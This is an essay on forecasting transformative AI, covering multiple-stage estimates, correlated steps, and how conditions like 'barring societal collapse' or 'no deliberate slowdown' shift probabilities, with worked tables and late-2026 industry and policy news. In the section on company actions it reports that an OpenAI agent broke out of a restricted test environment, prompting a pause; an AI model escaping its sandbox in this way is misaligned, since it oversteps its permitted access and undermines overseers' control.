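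Sanders said he could easily be persuaded to lower the requirement somewhat. He estimated that cutting it by a factor of 10 to 100 would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the cost step, which would raise the final estimate to between 0.65% and 0.9%. Even a large error in one step doesn't make near arrival probable if the other nine numbers are right.

The learning step matters because an AGI that learned no faster than people might miss the deadline. People take years to learn a job, and some of the feedback they learn from can't be hurried. Sanders pointed out that companies rarely hire a chief executive with under two years' experience, however clever and well read. Critics replied that thousands of copies of an AI can practise at the same time and pool what they learn, and that people can learn most physical skills from scratch in ten years. Sanders agreed that the step would be no obstacle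 if AGI already existed, and that it becomes one only if AGI arrives late, in 2038 for instance. The step's probability therefore depends on when the algorithms arrive, and a reader who expects them by 2030 should put it much higher than 40%.

### How correlation changes the product

Suppose each of five necessary steps, considered separately, has an 80% chance of success. If the steps are independent, the chance that all five succeed is 0.8^5, or 33%. If they all depend on one common cause, so that they succeed or fail together, the chance is 80%.

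Real cases will usually lie between the two. Suppose there is a 75% chance that AI becomes very good at research. If it does, each step has a 95% chance, and if it doesn't, each has a 35% chance. Each step considered separately still has an 80% chance (0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.35), but the conditional probabilities rise as the steps succeed:

| Step | Considered separately | Given that the earlier steps succeeded | Product so far |
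|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 80% | 88% | 71% |
| 3 | 80% | 92% | 65% |
| 4 | 80% | 94% | 61% |
| 5 | 80% | 95% | 58% |

Each success is evidence that AI is good at research, which makes the next success more likely. A forecaster who multiplies the separate 80% figures gets 33% instead of the correct 58%.

Correlation can also make the chance of completing every step lower than the product of the individual chances. If exactly one of the five steps always fails, and each is equally likely to be the one, every step has an 80% chance of success but the chance that all five succeed is zero. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought some of their own steps were negatively correlated, though less strongly, because a world close to transformative AGI would face higher risks of war and regulation.

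They were aware of the problem and answered that all their numbers were already conditional. For example, they assumed that a world on track for transformative AGI would build chip factories and power plants far faster than they are built today. Without that assumption, Sanders said, their 46% for chips and power would have been much lower.

That is a fair answer to the charge that they forgot about correlation, but it doesn't show that they adjusted enough. Their 70% for war rests largely on Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. Yet an earlier step assumes that the world massively expands chip production, and much of the new capacity could be built elsewhere. When a critic raised this, Sanders accepted that they might have relied too much on where factories stood in 2023.

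### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, thinks people make such mistakes so reliably that they should avoid the method altogether. His main example in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* (2016) comes from the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. At 50% per stage, the estimate for Trump was about 2%, but he went on to win the nomination.

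Yudkowsky argues that people fail to condition on the earlier stages, avoid probabilities close to 100%, and overlook other ways of reaching the outcome. Knowing about the first mistake isn't enough to avoid it, because it's hard to update far enough on an imagined success. In the summer of 2015, Silver would have had to imagine that Trump had already won primary after primary, and ask what he would then believe about Trump and Republican voters.

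Forecasters who are reluctant to use high probabilities underestimate the overall probability by a larger factor when there are more steps. Suppose every step has a 95% chance given the earlier ones, but a cautious forecaster writes 85%. With three steps, the estimate is 61% when it should be 86%. With ten, it is 20% when it should be 60%. Someone who wants an event to look improbable can keep splitting it into smaller steps, each with a modest-looking chance of failure.

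Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that this was too much to conclude from two examples, one of which was his own estimate of whether cryonics would work. He said his numbers had already been conditional. He also pointed out that businesses routinely use the method to estimate how many potential customers will end up buying, and that it works quite well. But a business can count how many people who reached each stage went on to the next, so it gets conditional probabilities without having to imagine that the earlier steps have happened. Nobody can count worlds in which cheap AGI exists and chip production is booming, so Kaufman's defence of the method applies only weakly to AI.

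### Are all ten steps necessary?

Conditional probabilities don't help if a step on the list has a substitute. Better algorithms need less computing power, which lowers running costs and reduces the number of new chips the world has to build, so faster progress on algorithms can make up for slower progress on chips. If five independent factors each have an even chance of turning out better than average, the chance that all five do is 1 in 32 (3%). But if they can compensate for one another, only their total matters. The total has a 50% chance of being better than average if each factor is as likely to be a given amount above average as below.

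Allyn-Feuer and Sanders tried to avoid this error by writing steps that didn't require a particular algorithm or design. They also calculated the cost step over a wide range of computing needs, which allows for some trade-offs. But the list still leaves out surprises that would speed up AI development. For instance, it includes wars that would delay AI, but not a war that leads governments to spend heavily on it.

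With an estimate this low, such omissions can matter more than everything on the list. Let r be the chance that the world reaches the milestone some other way if the listed path fails. Then

P(milestone) = 0.4% + 99.6% × r

If r is 5%, the total probability is 5.4%, more than thirteen times the original estimate, and nearly all of it comes from routes that the list leaves out. A critic suggested adding a term of this kind. Sanders replied that the estimate included no probability for such scenarios, that including them would give much higher numbers, and that doing so was very reasonable. This is a large concession, because it means that 0.4% is the probability of only one family of paths.

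The most likely route of this kind is AI that speeds up its own development. Sanders expected AI tools to speed up research about as much as earlier software tools had. He doubted that even a fourfold increase in researchers' productivity would be path-breaking, since experiments also need chips. METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before is evidence that he underestimated the speedup. But the dispute over experiment compute leaves his point about chips unresolved.

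*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* explains that listing routes instead of steps creates the opposite problem. If any of ten independent routes would be enough and each has a 3% chance, the chance that at least one works is 26%. If each has a 10% chance, which still sounds modest, that figure rises to 65%. An optimist who answers the ten steps with ten routes therefore has to estimate the small probabilities of the routes as carefully as the sceptic has to estimate the large probabilities of the steps.

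### An unusually hard milestone

The estimate is low largely because the contest's definition is strict. It excludes expensive superhuman AGI, as well as cheap AI that is brilliant at some jobs and poor at others. Sanders said they would have given higher probabilities for AI as smart as people, or for AI that more than doubled the world economy.

AI that met the contest's definition would almost certainly be transformative, but AI could be transformative in Karnofsky's sense without cheap robots or competence at nearly every job. The 0.4% is therefore at best a lower bound on the probability of transformative AI by 2043. It is even less informative about the Superhuman AI Researcher that Lifland and colleagues expect in 2027, which needs no body and can cost far more than $25 an hour.

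### How the steps look in late 2026

Self-driving cars were one of Sanders's main examples of slow learning. In 2023 he noted that they were taking much longer than teenagers to learn to drive, because simulations are imperfect and real-world feedback is expensive. He was already riding in driverless taxis in San Francisco, and thought it fairly likely that they would be in wide use across the United States by 2030. Slow learning matters much less once a company has a system that can drive, because it can copy that system into every car.

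The robot step remains unmet, since it requires cheap robots that can do nearly every physical job. Sanders wrote in 2023 that companies rarely used even remote-controlled robots, although plenty of people would have operated them for $1 an hour. He took this as a sign that the robot bodies themselves weren't good enough.

AI already costs less than $25 an hour to run for much of the writing and coding it does well. This isn't true for all human work, because AI can't yet do some of it at any price. The algorithm step has become more probable for the same reason that other forecasts have moved earlier. The number of additional chips and power plants needed depends on how efficient the algorithms are.

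These are invented figures for a reader who has become much more optimistic about almost everything since 2023:

| Step | Essay, 2023 | More optimistic reader |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 60% | 90% |
| Fast learning | 40% | 80% |
| Running costs | 16% | 70% |
| Robots | 60% | 60% |
| Chips and power | 46% | 80% |
| No derailment | 38% | 70% |
| All of them by 2043 | 0.4% | 17% |

The estimated chance of avoiding derailment rises along with the technical estimates because a milestone that could arrive in the early 2030s leaves time to recover from a war or a depression before 2043. Sanders made the same point about his own estimate. He expected transformative AGI, if it came at all, to come close to 2043, so even a short delay would push it past the deadline.

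The reader's estimate is more than forty times the essay's but still far below 80%. Without the robot step, the estimate would be 28%. This reader may really doubt several of the steps, or may just be reluctant to write 97%, and can't tell which from the product.

### What the method still rules out

Whatever the correlations, a conjunction can't be more probable than any of its parts. Anyone who calls transformative AI highly likely by some date must therefore give every necessary step at least 80%, and more than that if anything else could go wrong. The same is true of the conditional probabilities, which have to be very high when there are many of them. If they are all equal, each has to be at least this large:

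| Number of necessary steps | For 50% overall | For 80% overall | For 90% overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71% | 89% | 95% |
| 5 | 87% | 96% | 98% |
| 10 | 93% | 98% | 99% |

Such numbers can be right. By late March 2016, prediction markets gave Trump about a 75% chance of the nomination. The Alignment Forum's reference entry *Multiple stage fallacy* infers that this meant roughly an 80% chance of winning enough delegates, and a 90% chance of getting through the convention if he did. Both might have sounded overconfident without a market price. But by then Trump had won many primaries, and traders had seen delegates awarded under known rules.

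Forecasters of transformative AI have much less evidence about the later steps, such as the one from a superhuman researcher to AI that is superhuman at everything else. Someone might say "highly likely by 2035", meaning about 80%, and think transformative AI requires three things: AI that can automate research, enough computing power to run it at scale, and time for the results to change the economy. They would then have to give the three an average probability of about 93%. If they would give only 75% to one of them, they would have to lower the forecast or name another route that makes that step unnecessary and give its probability.

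## What does "barring societal collapse" change?

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders counted wars, pandemics and depressions among the events that could keep transformative AI from arriving by their forecast date. Many other forecasters ask readers to assume that no such event will happen. That assumption makes very little difference to a five-year forecast, because a collapse is unlikely in so short a time, but it can make a large difference to a fifty-year one. The size of the difference also depends on what counts as a collapse, which forecasters rarely specify.

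### Where the condition comes from

*Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) polled 35 people at a conference on machine intelligence in January 2011. It asked them by what year there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level machine intelligence, "assuming no global catastrophe halts progress". The median answers were 2028, 2050 and 2150.

Later surveys take their wording of this condition from Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom surveyed 170 people, including conference participants, members of a Greek AI association and some of the most cited AI researchers. They told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". The median dates for HLMI, under its older, easier definition, were 2022 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%.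 Grace and colleagues kept the instruction word for word in their own HLMI question.

Müller and Bostrom didn't explain why they included this condition, beyond a general wish to make their results comparable with earlier polls. Most likely, they wanted AI researchers to answer the question about AI and leave questions such as the chance of war to others. As Grace and colleagues warn, AI researchers may have no expertise in the non-technical factors that affect AI progress. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers made a similar point about his own argument for superintelligence. He wrote that considerations internal to AI can't rule out a nuclear war or a decision to stop developing AI, although people might argue on other grounds about how likely these are.

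But someone then has to combine the two answers, and people tend to drop the condition instead. Even Müller and Bostrom give the 2040–2050 and 2075 dates without it in their abstract, and they write in their conclusion that experts think AI will "very likely (with 90% probability)" reach human ability by 2075. That date also leaves out the 28 respondents, about one in six, who answered that HLMI would never have a 90% chance of existing. Open Philanthropy quoted the condition when it reviewed the survey, but someone who reads only the abstract would think the 2075 forecast was unconditional.

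### How much it changes the probability

Medical statisticians have the same problem when a patient can die before the event they are studying. *Statistical analysis of arthroplasty register data* gives the example of five patients with hip replacements. Three need a second operation, and the other two die before needing one. The standard method of estimating the risk of a second operation gives 100%, although only 60% of the patients had one, because it assumes that the two who died would have needed one if they had lived. According to *Modelling competing risks in nephrology research*, people have interpreted such estimates as probabilities in "an ideal world" where the competing events don't exist. A forecast that bars collapse likewise gives a probability for a world where collapse doesn't happen.

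The usual remedy is to model both events. *Competing risks and the clinical community* describes a model in which a patient starts in one state and can leave it by either of two events, each with its own hazard rate. For AI, let h be the hazard rate for arrival and d the hazard rate for collapse. Suppose that both rates are constant and independent, and that a collapse rules out arrival before the deadline, T years from now.

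If there is no collapse, the chance that AI still hasn't arrived after T years is e^(−hT), so the conditional probability is

P(arrival by T, given no collapse) = 1 − e^(−hT)

For the unconditional probability, AI can arrive at time t only if neither event has happened yet, which has a probability of e^(−(h+d)t). The chance of arrival in a short interval around t is that probability times h times the length of the interval. Adding up all the intervals from now until T gives

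P(arrival by T) = [h/(h+d)] × (1 − e^(−(h+d)T))

The second factor is the chance that either event has happened by T, and h/(h+d) is the chance that the one that happened first was AI. These are two invented cases with the same risk of collapse:

| | Near forecast | Distant forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard rate for arrival | 15% a year | 2% a year |
| Hazard rate for collapse | 1% a year | 1% a year |
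| Deadline | 5 years | 50 years |
| Chance of arrival, given no collapse | 53% | 63% |
| Chance of arrival, unconditionally | 52% | 52% |

Assuming no societal collapse adds about one percentage point to the near forecast and eleven to the distant one. Without that assumption, both forecasters give the same probability of arrival by their deadlines, but a reader who compared only the conditional figures would think the distant forecaster was more confident.

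Over centuries, the risk of collapse can affect a forecast more than the forecaster's beliefs about AI do. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, Tomasik gave human-level AI about a 75% chance within about 300 years, conditional on no major disasters. If the hazard rate is constant, it is 0.46% a year. The unconditional probability falls to 45% with a disaster rate of 0.5% a year, and to 31% with a rate of 1%.

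### How likely would a collapse have to be?

Suppose a forecaster gives transformative AI a 90% chance of arriving within five years, barring collapse. This implies a hazard rate for arrival of 46% a year. The unconditional probability would fall below 80% only if the hazard rate for collapse were above about 7.6% a year, which is nearly a one-in-three chance of collapse within the five years.

Only the products hT and dT appear in the formulas, so a tenth of the annual risk has the same effect when the deadline is ten times as far away. The table gives the collapse rate at which a forecast stops being "highly likely" once the condition "barring societal collapse" is removed.

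| Deadline | If the conditional probability is 90% | If it is 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 7.6% a year | 3.5% a year |
| 10 years | 3.8% a year | 1.8% a year |
| 20 years | 1.9% a year | 0.9% a year |
| 50 years | 0.8% a year | 0.4% a year |

Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave 2075, then 63 years away, as the date for a 90% chance. Over that period, a collapse rate of 0.6% a year would lower that chance to 80%.

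Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimates of the risk of derailment by war, pandemic and depression are among the more pessimistic. Spread evenly over the twenty years from 2023, they come to about 1.8%, 0.5% and 0.3% a year, or 2.6% together. That combined rate would reduce a 90% five-year forecast only to 86%, and it would take about three times that rate to bring the forecast below 80%. But 2.6% a year would be more than enough to bring a 90% twenty-year forecast below 80%.

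The historical record also suggests a rate well below 7.6%. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. A simple rule from the mathematician Laplace estimates the yearly rate of something that hasn't happened yet as one divided by the number of years plus two, which gives 1/83, or 1.2%. If the rate had been 7.6%, the chance of getting through those 81 years without a nuclear attack would have been about 0.2%. The estimate is crude, since 2026 may be more dangerous than the average year since 1945. But it covers any use of a nuclear weapon, and a single strike probably wouldn't end AI research.

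Forecasts of human extinction are lower still. In 2022 the organisers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked superforecasters and experts for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Grace and colleagues report medians of 0.38% for the superforecasters, 3% for the AI experts and 4.75% for general experts on existential risk. Even 4.75% comes to only about 0.06% a year. This can't be used as an estimate of the risk of collapse, because it covers a single cause and a society can collapse without everyone dying. But even if the yearly risk of collapse from all causes were fifty times as high, it would be only about 3%.

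So a forecaster who says that transformative AI is highly likely within five years, barring collapse, could nearly always drop the condition and lower the probability by a few points. The condition draws attention to a minor source of doubt. A conditional probability of 90% leaves a 10% chance that transformative AI won't arrive in time even without a collapse. If the collapse rate is 1% a year, removing the condition raises that chance only to about 11%.

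### Wars, crashes and power shortages

Events much smaller than a societal collapse could also delay transformative AI. A war over Taiwan's chip factories, a financial crash or an electricity shortage could each hold it back while most of the world's laboratories carried on as usual.

These events would delay AI rather than end its development, and a delay of a given length lowers the probability in a near forecast more than in a distant one. If AI development stopped completely for two years, starting now, a 90% chance of transformative AI within five years would fall to 75%, because only three years of development would remain. A 90% chance within twenty years would fall only to 87%. Near forecasts are therefore fairly sensitive to ordinary setbacks, even though the risk of collapse hardly affects them.

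Even so, the chance of that two-year halt would have to be about two in three to bring the 90% five-year forecast below 80%. If the forecast started at 85%, a 30% chance of the same halt would be enough.

A real shock would probably slow AI progress without stopping it. If a war cut off the supply of new chips, data centres elsewhere would keep running, and companies could move computing power from their customers to their own research. A Superhuman AI Researcher needs only one company's computing power, so the war might not delay it by much. Transformative AI would probably be delayed more, since it depends on running AI systems across the economy, which takes far more chips.

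A financial crash would slow AI progress mainly by reducing investment. Companies would build fewer data centres, though they would keep the chips they had already bought. If a crash halved the pace of progress after one year, the Automated Coder would arrive about nine months later under the simple uplift model described earlier. That delay could matter a lot to a forecast for 2028 but hardly at all to one for 2040.

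Power shortages are the hardest of these to classify. A sudden loss of fuel supplies is clearly a disruption, but companies that can't connect new data centres to the grid fast enough have reached a limit on growth. Chalmers, who divided the things that could prevent AI into a lack of motivation and unfavourable circumstances, noticed the same difficulty. He admitted that the line is blurry between circumstances that stop people from using an ability and those that mean they never had it, and wrote that limited resources could fall on either side. The AI Futures Project includes limits on electricity in its forecasts. If another forecaster calls them a disruption and excludes them, the two probabilities aren't comparable, even for the same milestone and date.

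None of the usual wordings makes clear which of these events it covers. The table shows whether, on a plain reading, the forecast still applies after each event.

| Wording | Global nuclear war | War over Taiwan's chip factories | People choose to stop developing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Barring societal collapse" | Yes | No | No |
| Sandberg and Bostrom: no global catastrophe halts progress | Yes | Probably not | No |
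| Müller and Bostrom: science continues without major negative disruption | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| Tomasik: no major disasters, such as sustained world economic collapse | Yes | Unclear | No |
| Chalmers: "absent defeaters" | Yes | Probably | Yes |

Respondents who read the Müller and Bostrom wording differently were answering different questions, and a survey that pools their answers can't separate them.

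The more events a forecast's condition excludes, the further its conditional probability can be above the unconditional one. This table starts from a conditional probability of 90% and calculates the unconditional probability, using invented rates for the excluded events. It assumes that any such event prevents transformative AI from arriving before the deadline, so it overstates the effect of events that cause only short delays.

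| What the condition excludes | Combined rate | 90% within 5 years becomes | 90% within 20 years becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse | 1% a year | 89% | 84% |
| Collapse and major wars | 3% a year | 86% | 75% |
| Any serious interruption | 10% a year | 77% | 53% |

Excluding any serious interruption can therefore raise the forecast probability of transformative AI within twenty years from close to an even chance to 90%. Even over five years, it can determine whether the forecast is "highly likely".

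### If AI causes the collapse

The calculations so far treat the arrival of transformative AI and societal collapse as independent, but rapid progress in AI could make a collapse more likely. Grace and colleagues found that 73% of respondents saw reason for substantial or extreme concern about AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses. Countries might also be more willing to go to war over AI if they expect it to determine which of them is strongest.

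Nobody can measure such a link from the events themselves. *Competing risks data in clinical oncology* explains that when a patient dies of one cause, researchers can't observe when another would have killed them, so they can't test whether the two causes were independent. Similarly, survivors of a collapse couldn't observe when AI would otherwise have arrived.

If collapse is more likely when AI advances quickly, that changes what "barring societal collapse" means. Suppose AI is equally likely to be on a fast path or a slow one. On the fast path, a collapse comes first in 20% of cases, and AI arrives by the deadline in 90% of the rest. On the slow path, those figures are 2% and 10%.

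- The unconditional chance of arrival is 41% (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.98 × 0.1).
- The chance given that no collapse happens is 46%, because the futures without a collapse are more often on the slow path.
- If something made collapse impossible without changing anything else, the chance would be 50%.

The forecast "barring collapse" could be either 46% or 50%, depending on how the phrase is read. Survey respondents who are told to assume that science continues probably imagine the present world without the danger, which is the 50% reading. Someone who later checks the forecast against what happened will use the 46% reading. The gap is small here, but it grows as the link gets stronger.

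It also matters whether a collapse comes before or after AI arrives. Suppose transformative AI has a 60% chance of arriving by 2035, that in a tenth of those cases it causes a collapse before the end of that year, and that nothing else could cause one. The condition "no collapse by 2035" then excludes 6% of all futures, all of which include the arrival of AI. This lowers the probability of AI from 60% to 54/94, or about 57%. To avoid this, the forecaster has to exclude only collapses that come before AI arrives.

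The median respondent to Grace and colleagues' survey gave a 5% or 10% chance, depending on the wording, that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, so a figure of 10% is not far-fetched. People planning how to prevent such an outcome most need to know about the futures that a forecast excludes when it assumes no collapse.

### Conditions that make a forecast impossible to refute

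Chalmers argued that human-level AI will arrive within centuries, followed by superintelligence, "absent defeaters". He defined a defeater as anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems, and gave disasters, disinclination and active prevention as examples. He avoided defining it as anything that would prevent the outcome, because that would make his conclusion almost trivial.

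A critic writing for IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, missed that distinction after hearing Chalmers give the argument as a talk, and took "absent defeaters" to mean the absence of anything that might get in the way. The paper's definition is narrower, so Chalmers would be wrong if the world stayed peaceful, kept trying to build AI and still had none after several centuries. But "disinclination" could include investors losing interest because AI research has stopped producing results, which is what we would expect if AI were harder to build than Chalmers thought.

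Someone can use a broad condition to raise a probability without changing their mind about anything. If AI can't arrive by the date when the condition fails, then

P(arrival, given the condition) = P(arrival) / P(condition holds)

Suppose a forecaster gives transformative AI a 50% chance by 2035. If they set aside a 5% chance of collapse, and transformative AI wouldn't arrive by 2035 in any of the excluded futures, they can report 53%. If they also set aside wars, crashes and shortages, bringing the excluded futures to 20%, they can report 63%. If the excluded futures come to 37.5%, they can report 80% and call transformative AI "highly likely". If they exclude everything that could delay it past 2035, they can report 100%. The forecaster's beliefs are the same in every case, so a reader who sees only the conditional probability can't tell how much of it comes from evidence about AI.

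A forecaster can avoid misleading readers by also publishing the probability that the condition holds. A forecast of "80%, if nothing goes seriously wrong" sounds much less confident alongside a 37.5% chance that something does go seriously wrong.

### Delays that become disruptions afterwards

A forecaster can also leave the condition vague and decide what it meant after the deadline, when there will probably be some event to blame for a failed forecast. Suppose a forecaster could plausibly blame any of ten kinds of event, such as a recession, a trade dispute or a regional war, and each has an independent 10% chance of happening within five years. The chance that at least one happens is then 65%.

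Excusing failed forecasts can make a mediocre record look very good. Suppose a forecaster makes 100 forecasts, each for a different milestone, and 60 come true. If the forecaster finds an excuse for 65% of the 40 failures, 26 of them no longer count. That leaves 60 successes and 14 failures, an apparent success rate of 81%. The forecaster then seems well calibrated at "highly likely", although the real rate was 60%.

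The excuses distort the record only because the forecaster applies them to failures alone. If the forecaster also excluded the successes that happened despite the same events, 39 of the 60 successes would be removed. The remaining 21 successes and 14 failures would again give a success rate of 60%, provided the events had no effect on whether the forecasts came true. But few forecasters would exclude a correct prediction because a recession happened before it came true.

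A forecaster who wants to exclude a war over Taiwan can say so in advance, in terms that someone else could check. For example, the forecast might be void if worldwide deliveries of advanced AI chips fall by half for at least a year before the milestone is reached. It would then be void even if the AI arrived on time.

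## What does "barring a deliberate slowdown" change?

Companies and governments can also delay AI on purpose. Excluding a deliberate slowdown usually changes a near-term forecast more than excluding collapse does, because a slowdown is much more likely in the next few years. By late 2026, two leading AI companies had held back some of their own work.

### What the AI Futures Project assumes

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project admitted it had been unclear whether its dates were predictions of what would actually happen. Its supplementary materials implied that the forecasters had allowed for government intervention and other non-technical delays, but they hadn't thought much about the question, and some had explicitly assumed there would be no such delays. They decided to forecast from then on what happens if AI development goes "as fast as is technically feasible". They thought this would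 be more informative than trying to account for every possible level of slowdown.

The change makes the group's older forecasts harder to compare with its newer ones. A forecaster who had allowed for regulation and then stopped doing so would have moved their forecast earlier without learning anything new about AI.

The new rule suits a legislator deciding whether to slow AI down, who needs to know what will happen if nobody does. It is less useful to a university planning its courses, which has no influence over AI companies and needs a forecast that accounts for the chance of a deliberate slowdown. If the university reads the project's number as that kind of forecast, it will probably prepare for too early a date.

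Readers can easily miss that a forecast assumes no deliberate slowdown. In November, Lifland and colleagues titled their forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All" and put the condition that there is no substantial deliberate slowdown in brackets in the text.

Taken literally, the August version of the condition has already failed, because companies have since chosen to go slower than they could. The November version allows short delays but doesn't define a "substantial" one, which matters because a two-year delay would affect a forecast for 2027 far more than a six-week one.

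### Converting the forecast

Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 60% chance of arriving by some date if nobody slows AI down, and a 10% chance if somebody does. If the chance of a slowdown is 30%, the unconditional probability is

0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10% = 45%

On the American intelligence scale, the forecaster could call the milestone "likely" at 60%. At 45%, it is less likely than not.

The result also depends on how much a slowdown would reduce the chance of arrival. A slowdown that is short or starts late might reduce it only to 40%.

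| Chance of a slowdown | Overall, if a slowdown cuts 60% to 10% | Overall, if it cuts 60% to 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55% | 58% |
| 30% | 45% | 54% |
| 50% | 35% | 50% |

If a forecast is only just "highly likely", even a small chance of a deliberate slowdown can mean it no longer qualifies. For example, if the probability of transformative AI is 85% without a slowdown and 10% with one, a 7% chance of a slowdown brings the overall probability below 80%.

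### Observing no slowdown and supposing none

Like "barring collapse", "if there is no slowdown" can mean two things: that we learn afterwards that none happened, or that we suppose nobody imposes one while everything else stays the same. The probability of transformative AI can differ between these two readings, and the difference can be much larger for a slowdown than for a collapse.

In 50 of 100 hypothetical worlds, AI progress is fast, and transformative AI has an 80% chance of arriving by the deadline if nobody intervenes. In the other 50, progress is slow, and that chance is 20%. Fast progress alarms people, so deliberate slowdowns happen in 60% of the fast worlds but only 10% of the slow ones.

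- If nobody imposes a slowdown in any of the worlds, AI arrives in 40 of the fast ones and 10 of the slow ones. The probability is 50%.
- If slowdowns happen as described, 20 fast worlds and 45 slow worlds go without one. AI arrives in 16 and 9 of these, or 25 out of 65. The probability is about 38%.

The second figure is lower because the absence of a deliberate slowdown is evidence that AI is advancing slowly. If AI had been advancing quickly, somebody would probably have intervened to slow it down.

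The 50% is the chance that AI would arrive by the deadline if everyone left it alone, which is what the AI Futures Project means by "technically feasible". The 38% is the chance that it arrived by then, given that we look back after the deadline and see that nobody intervened.

Converting to an unconditional forecast also requires the 38%. If a slowdown always delays AI past the deadline, AI arrives in 25 of the 100 worlds, which is 38% of the 65 without a slowdown. The unconditional forecast is therefore 25%, or 38% multiplied by the 65% chance of no slowdown. Using the project's kind of number, 50%, in place of the 38% would give 33%, which is too high.

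If slowdowns were more common on the slow path, the error would go the other way. With the two slowdown rates swapped, AI arrives in 40 of the 65 worlds without a slowdown, or 62%. This could happen because a slow path gives governments more time to pass laws. Oscar, in *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI* (December 2026), considers both effects and expects the extra time to matter more. ("Pacing" means deliberately limiting the speed of AI development, and TED-AI is Top-Expert-Dominating AI.) That seems plausible for legislation, but voluntary slowdowns by companies might be more common on the fast path, since a company can react to alarming results within days.

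Prediction markets don't easily capture this distinction. A market can take bets on whether AI arrives and refund them if there is a slowdown. The price would then tend towards the 38%, because the bets only count if there is no slowdown. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives a political example. A bad economy might help the Democrats win an election and then continue after it. Market prices would correctly reflect a link between their victory and a bad economy, but that wouldn't show that voting for them had caused it.

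One remedy is to split the forecast by whatever affects both the condition and the outcome, which in the example of the 100 worlds is the speed of the path. Without a slowdown, the chance of arrival is 80% on the fast path and 20% on the slow one. Weighting the two paths equally, as they were at the start, gives 50% again. Alexander suggests that AI forecasters could do this with many variables at once. Ten yes-or-no variables already produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for people to work through. Nobody yet knows how well this works. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing AI forecasters on a computer strategy game because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens, which they can't do with AI policy.

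### What the companies have done

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, and that work on preventing risks needed time to keep up. This somewhat supports the idea that fast progress makes a slowdown more likely.

*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) describes several steps the company has since taken. It delayed the start of training for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also paused general releases of new frontier models until it improves its safeguards against misuse, and is moving more than 100 staff to safety and security work. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using that model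 in research on future models.

These delays matter to a company whose American rivals are rarely more than a few months behind or ahead, but they are small compared with the uncertainty in most forecasts. If Anthropic trained three such models a year, the 14-day waits would add up to six weeks, and its researchers could keep working with older models during them. Pausing general releases may not slow research, since the company can still use the models itself.

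OpenAI reports that it temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models in September, after one of its AI agents broke out of a restricted test environment. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how capable AI can become relative to people, and pass each limit only with adequate safeguards. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They also wrote that it is imperative to keep building smarter AI.

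Even the choice of measure is unsettled. OpenAI favours perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Anthropic's chief science officer replied a few days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but pointed out that perplexity doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve science problems. A company could therefore stay within a perplexity limit while its models became much better at AI research.

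The proposals make an eventual agreement more likely than in the summer, when the request came mainly from the companies' employees. But an agreement can't delay anything while it has no limit, measure or inspector.

### What governments have done

The American government has so far encouraged AI companies to keep going. On 29 September, the White House published an accord of voluntary safety commitments. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the president's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

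Members of Congress want to go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three major proposals, all of which would let the government block dangerous models. One, the draft SAFE AI Act, would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. None is law, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. Even if Congress passed the act in January 2027, they wouldn't start until about July 2028, too late to affect a forecast for 2027.

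An international agreement would probably take longer still. The UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026) that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI. The compact would cover oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks. Any of these could slow development somewhat, but that isn't the compact's main purpose.

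### Competition

Companies have strong reasons not to slow down alone, and slowing down together carries legal risks. The Associated Press reported in September, in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, that chatbot subscribers had sued the four companies, arguing that public support for a slowdown from the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that each company could adopt common limits individually. This might reduce the legal risk, but a company can more easily drop a promise it has made only to itself.

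Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should regulate itself at all. He notes that Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to Amodei's first essay, but that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to go public. A company that waits can lose its lead, and one that is behind may suspect that the leader's proposed rules would keep it behind.

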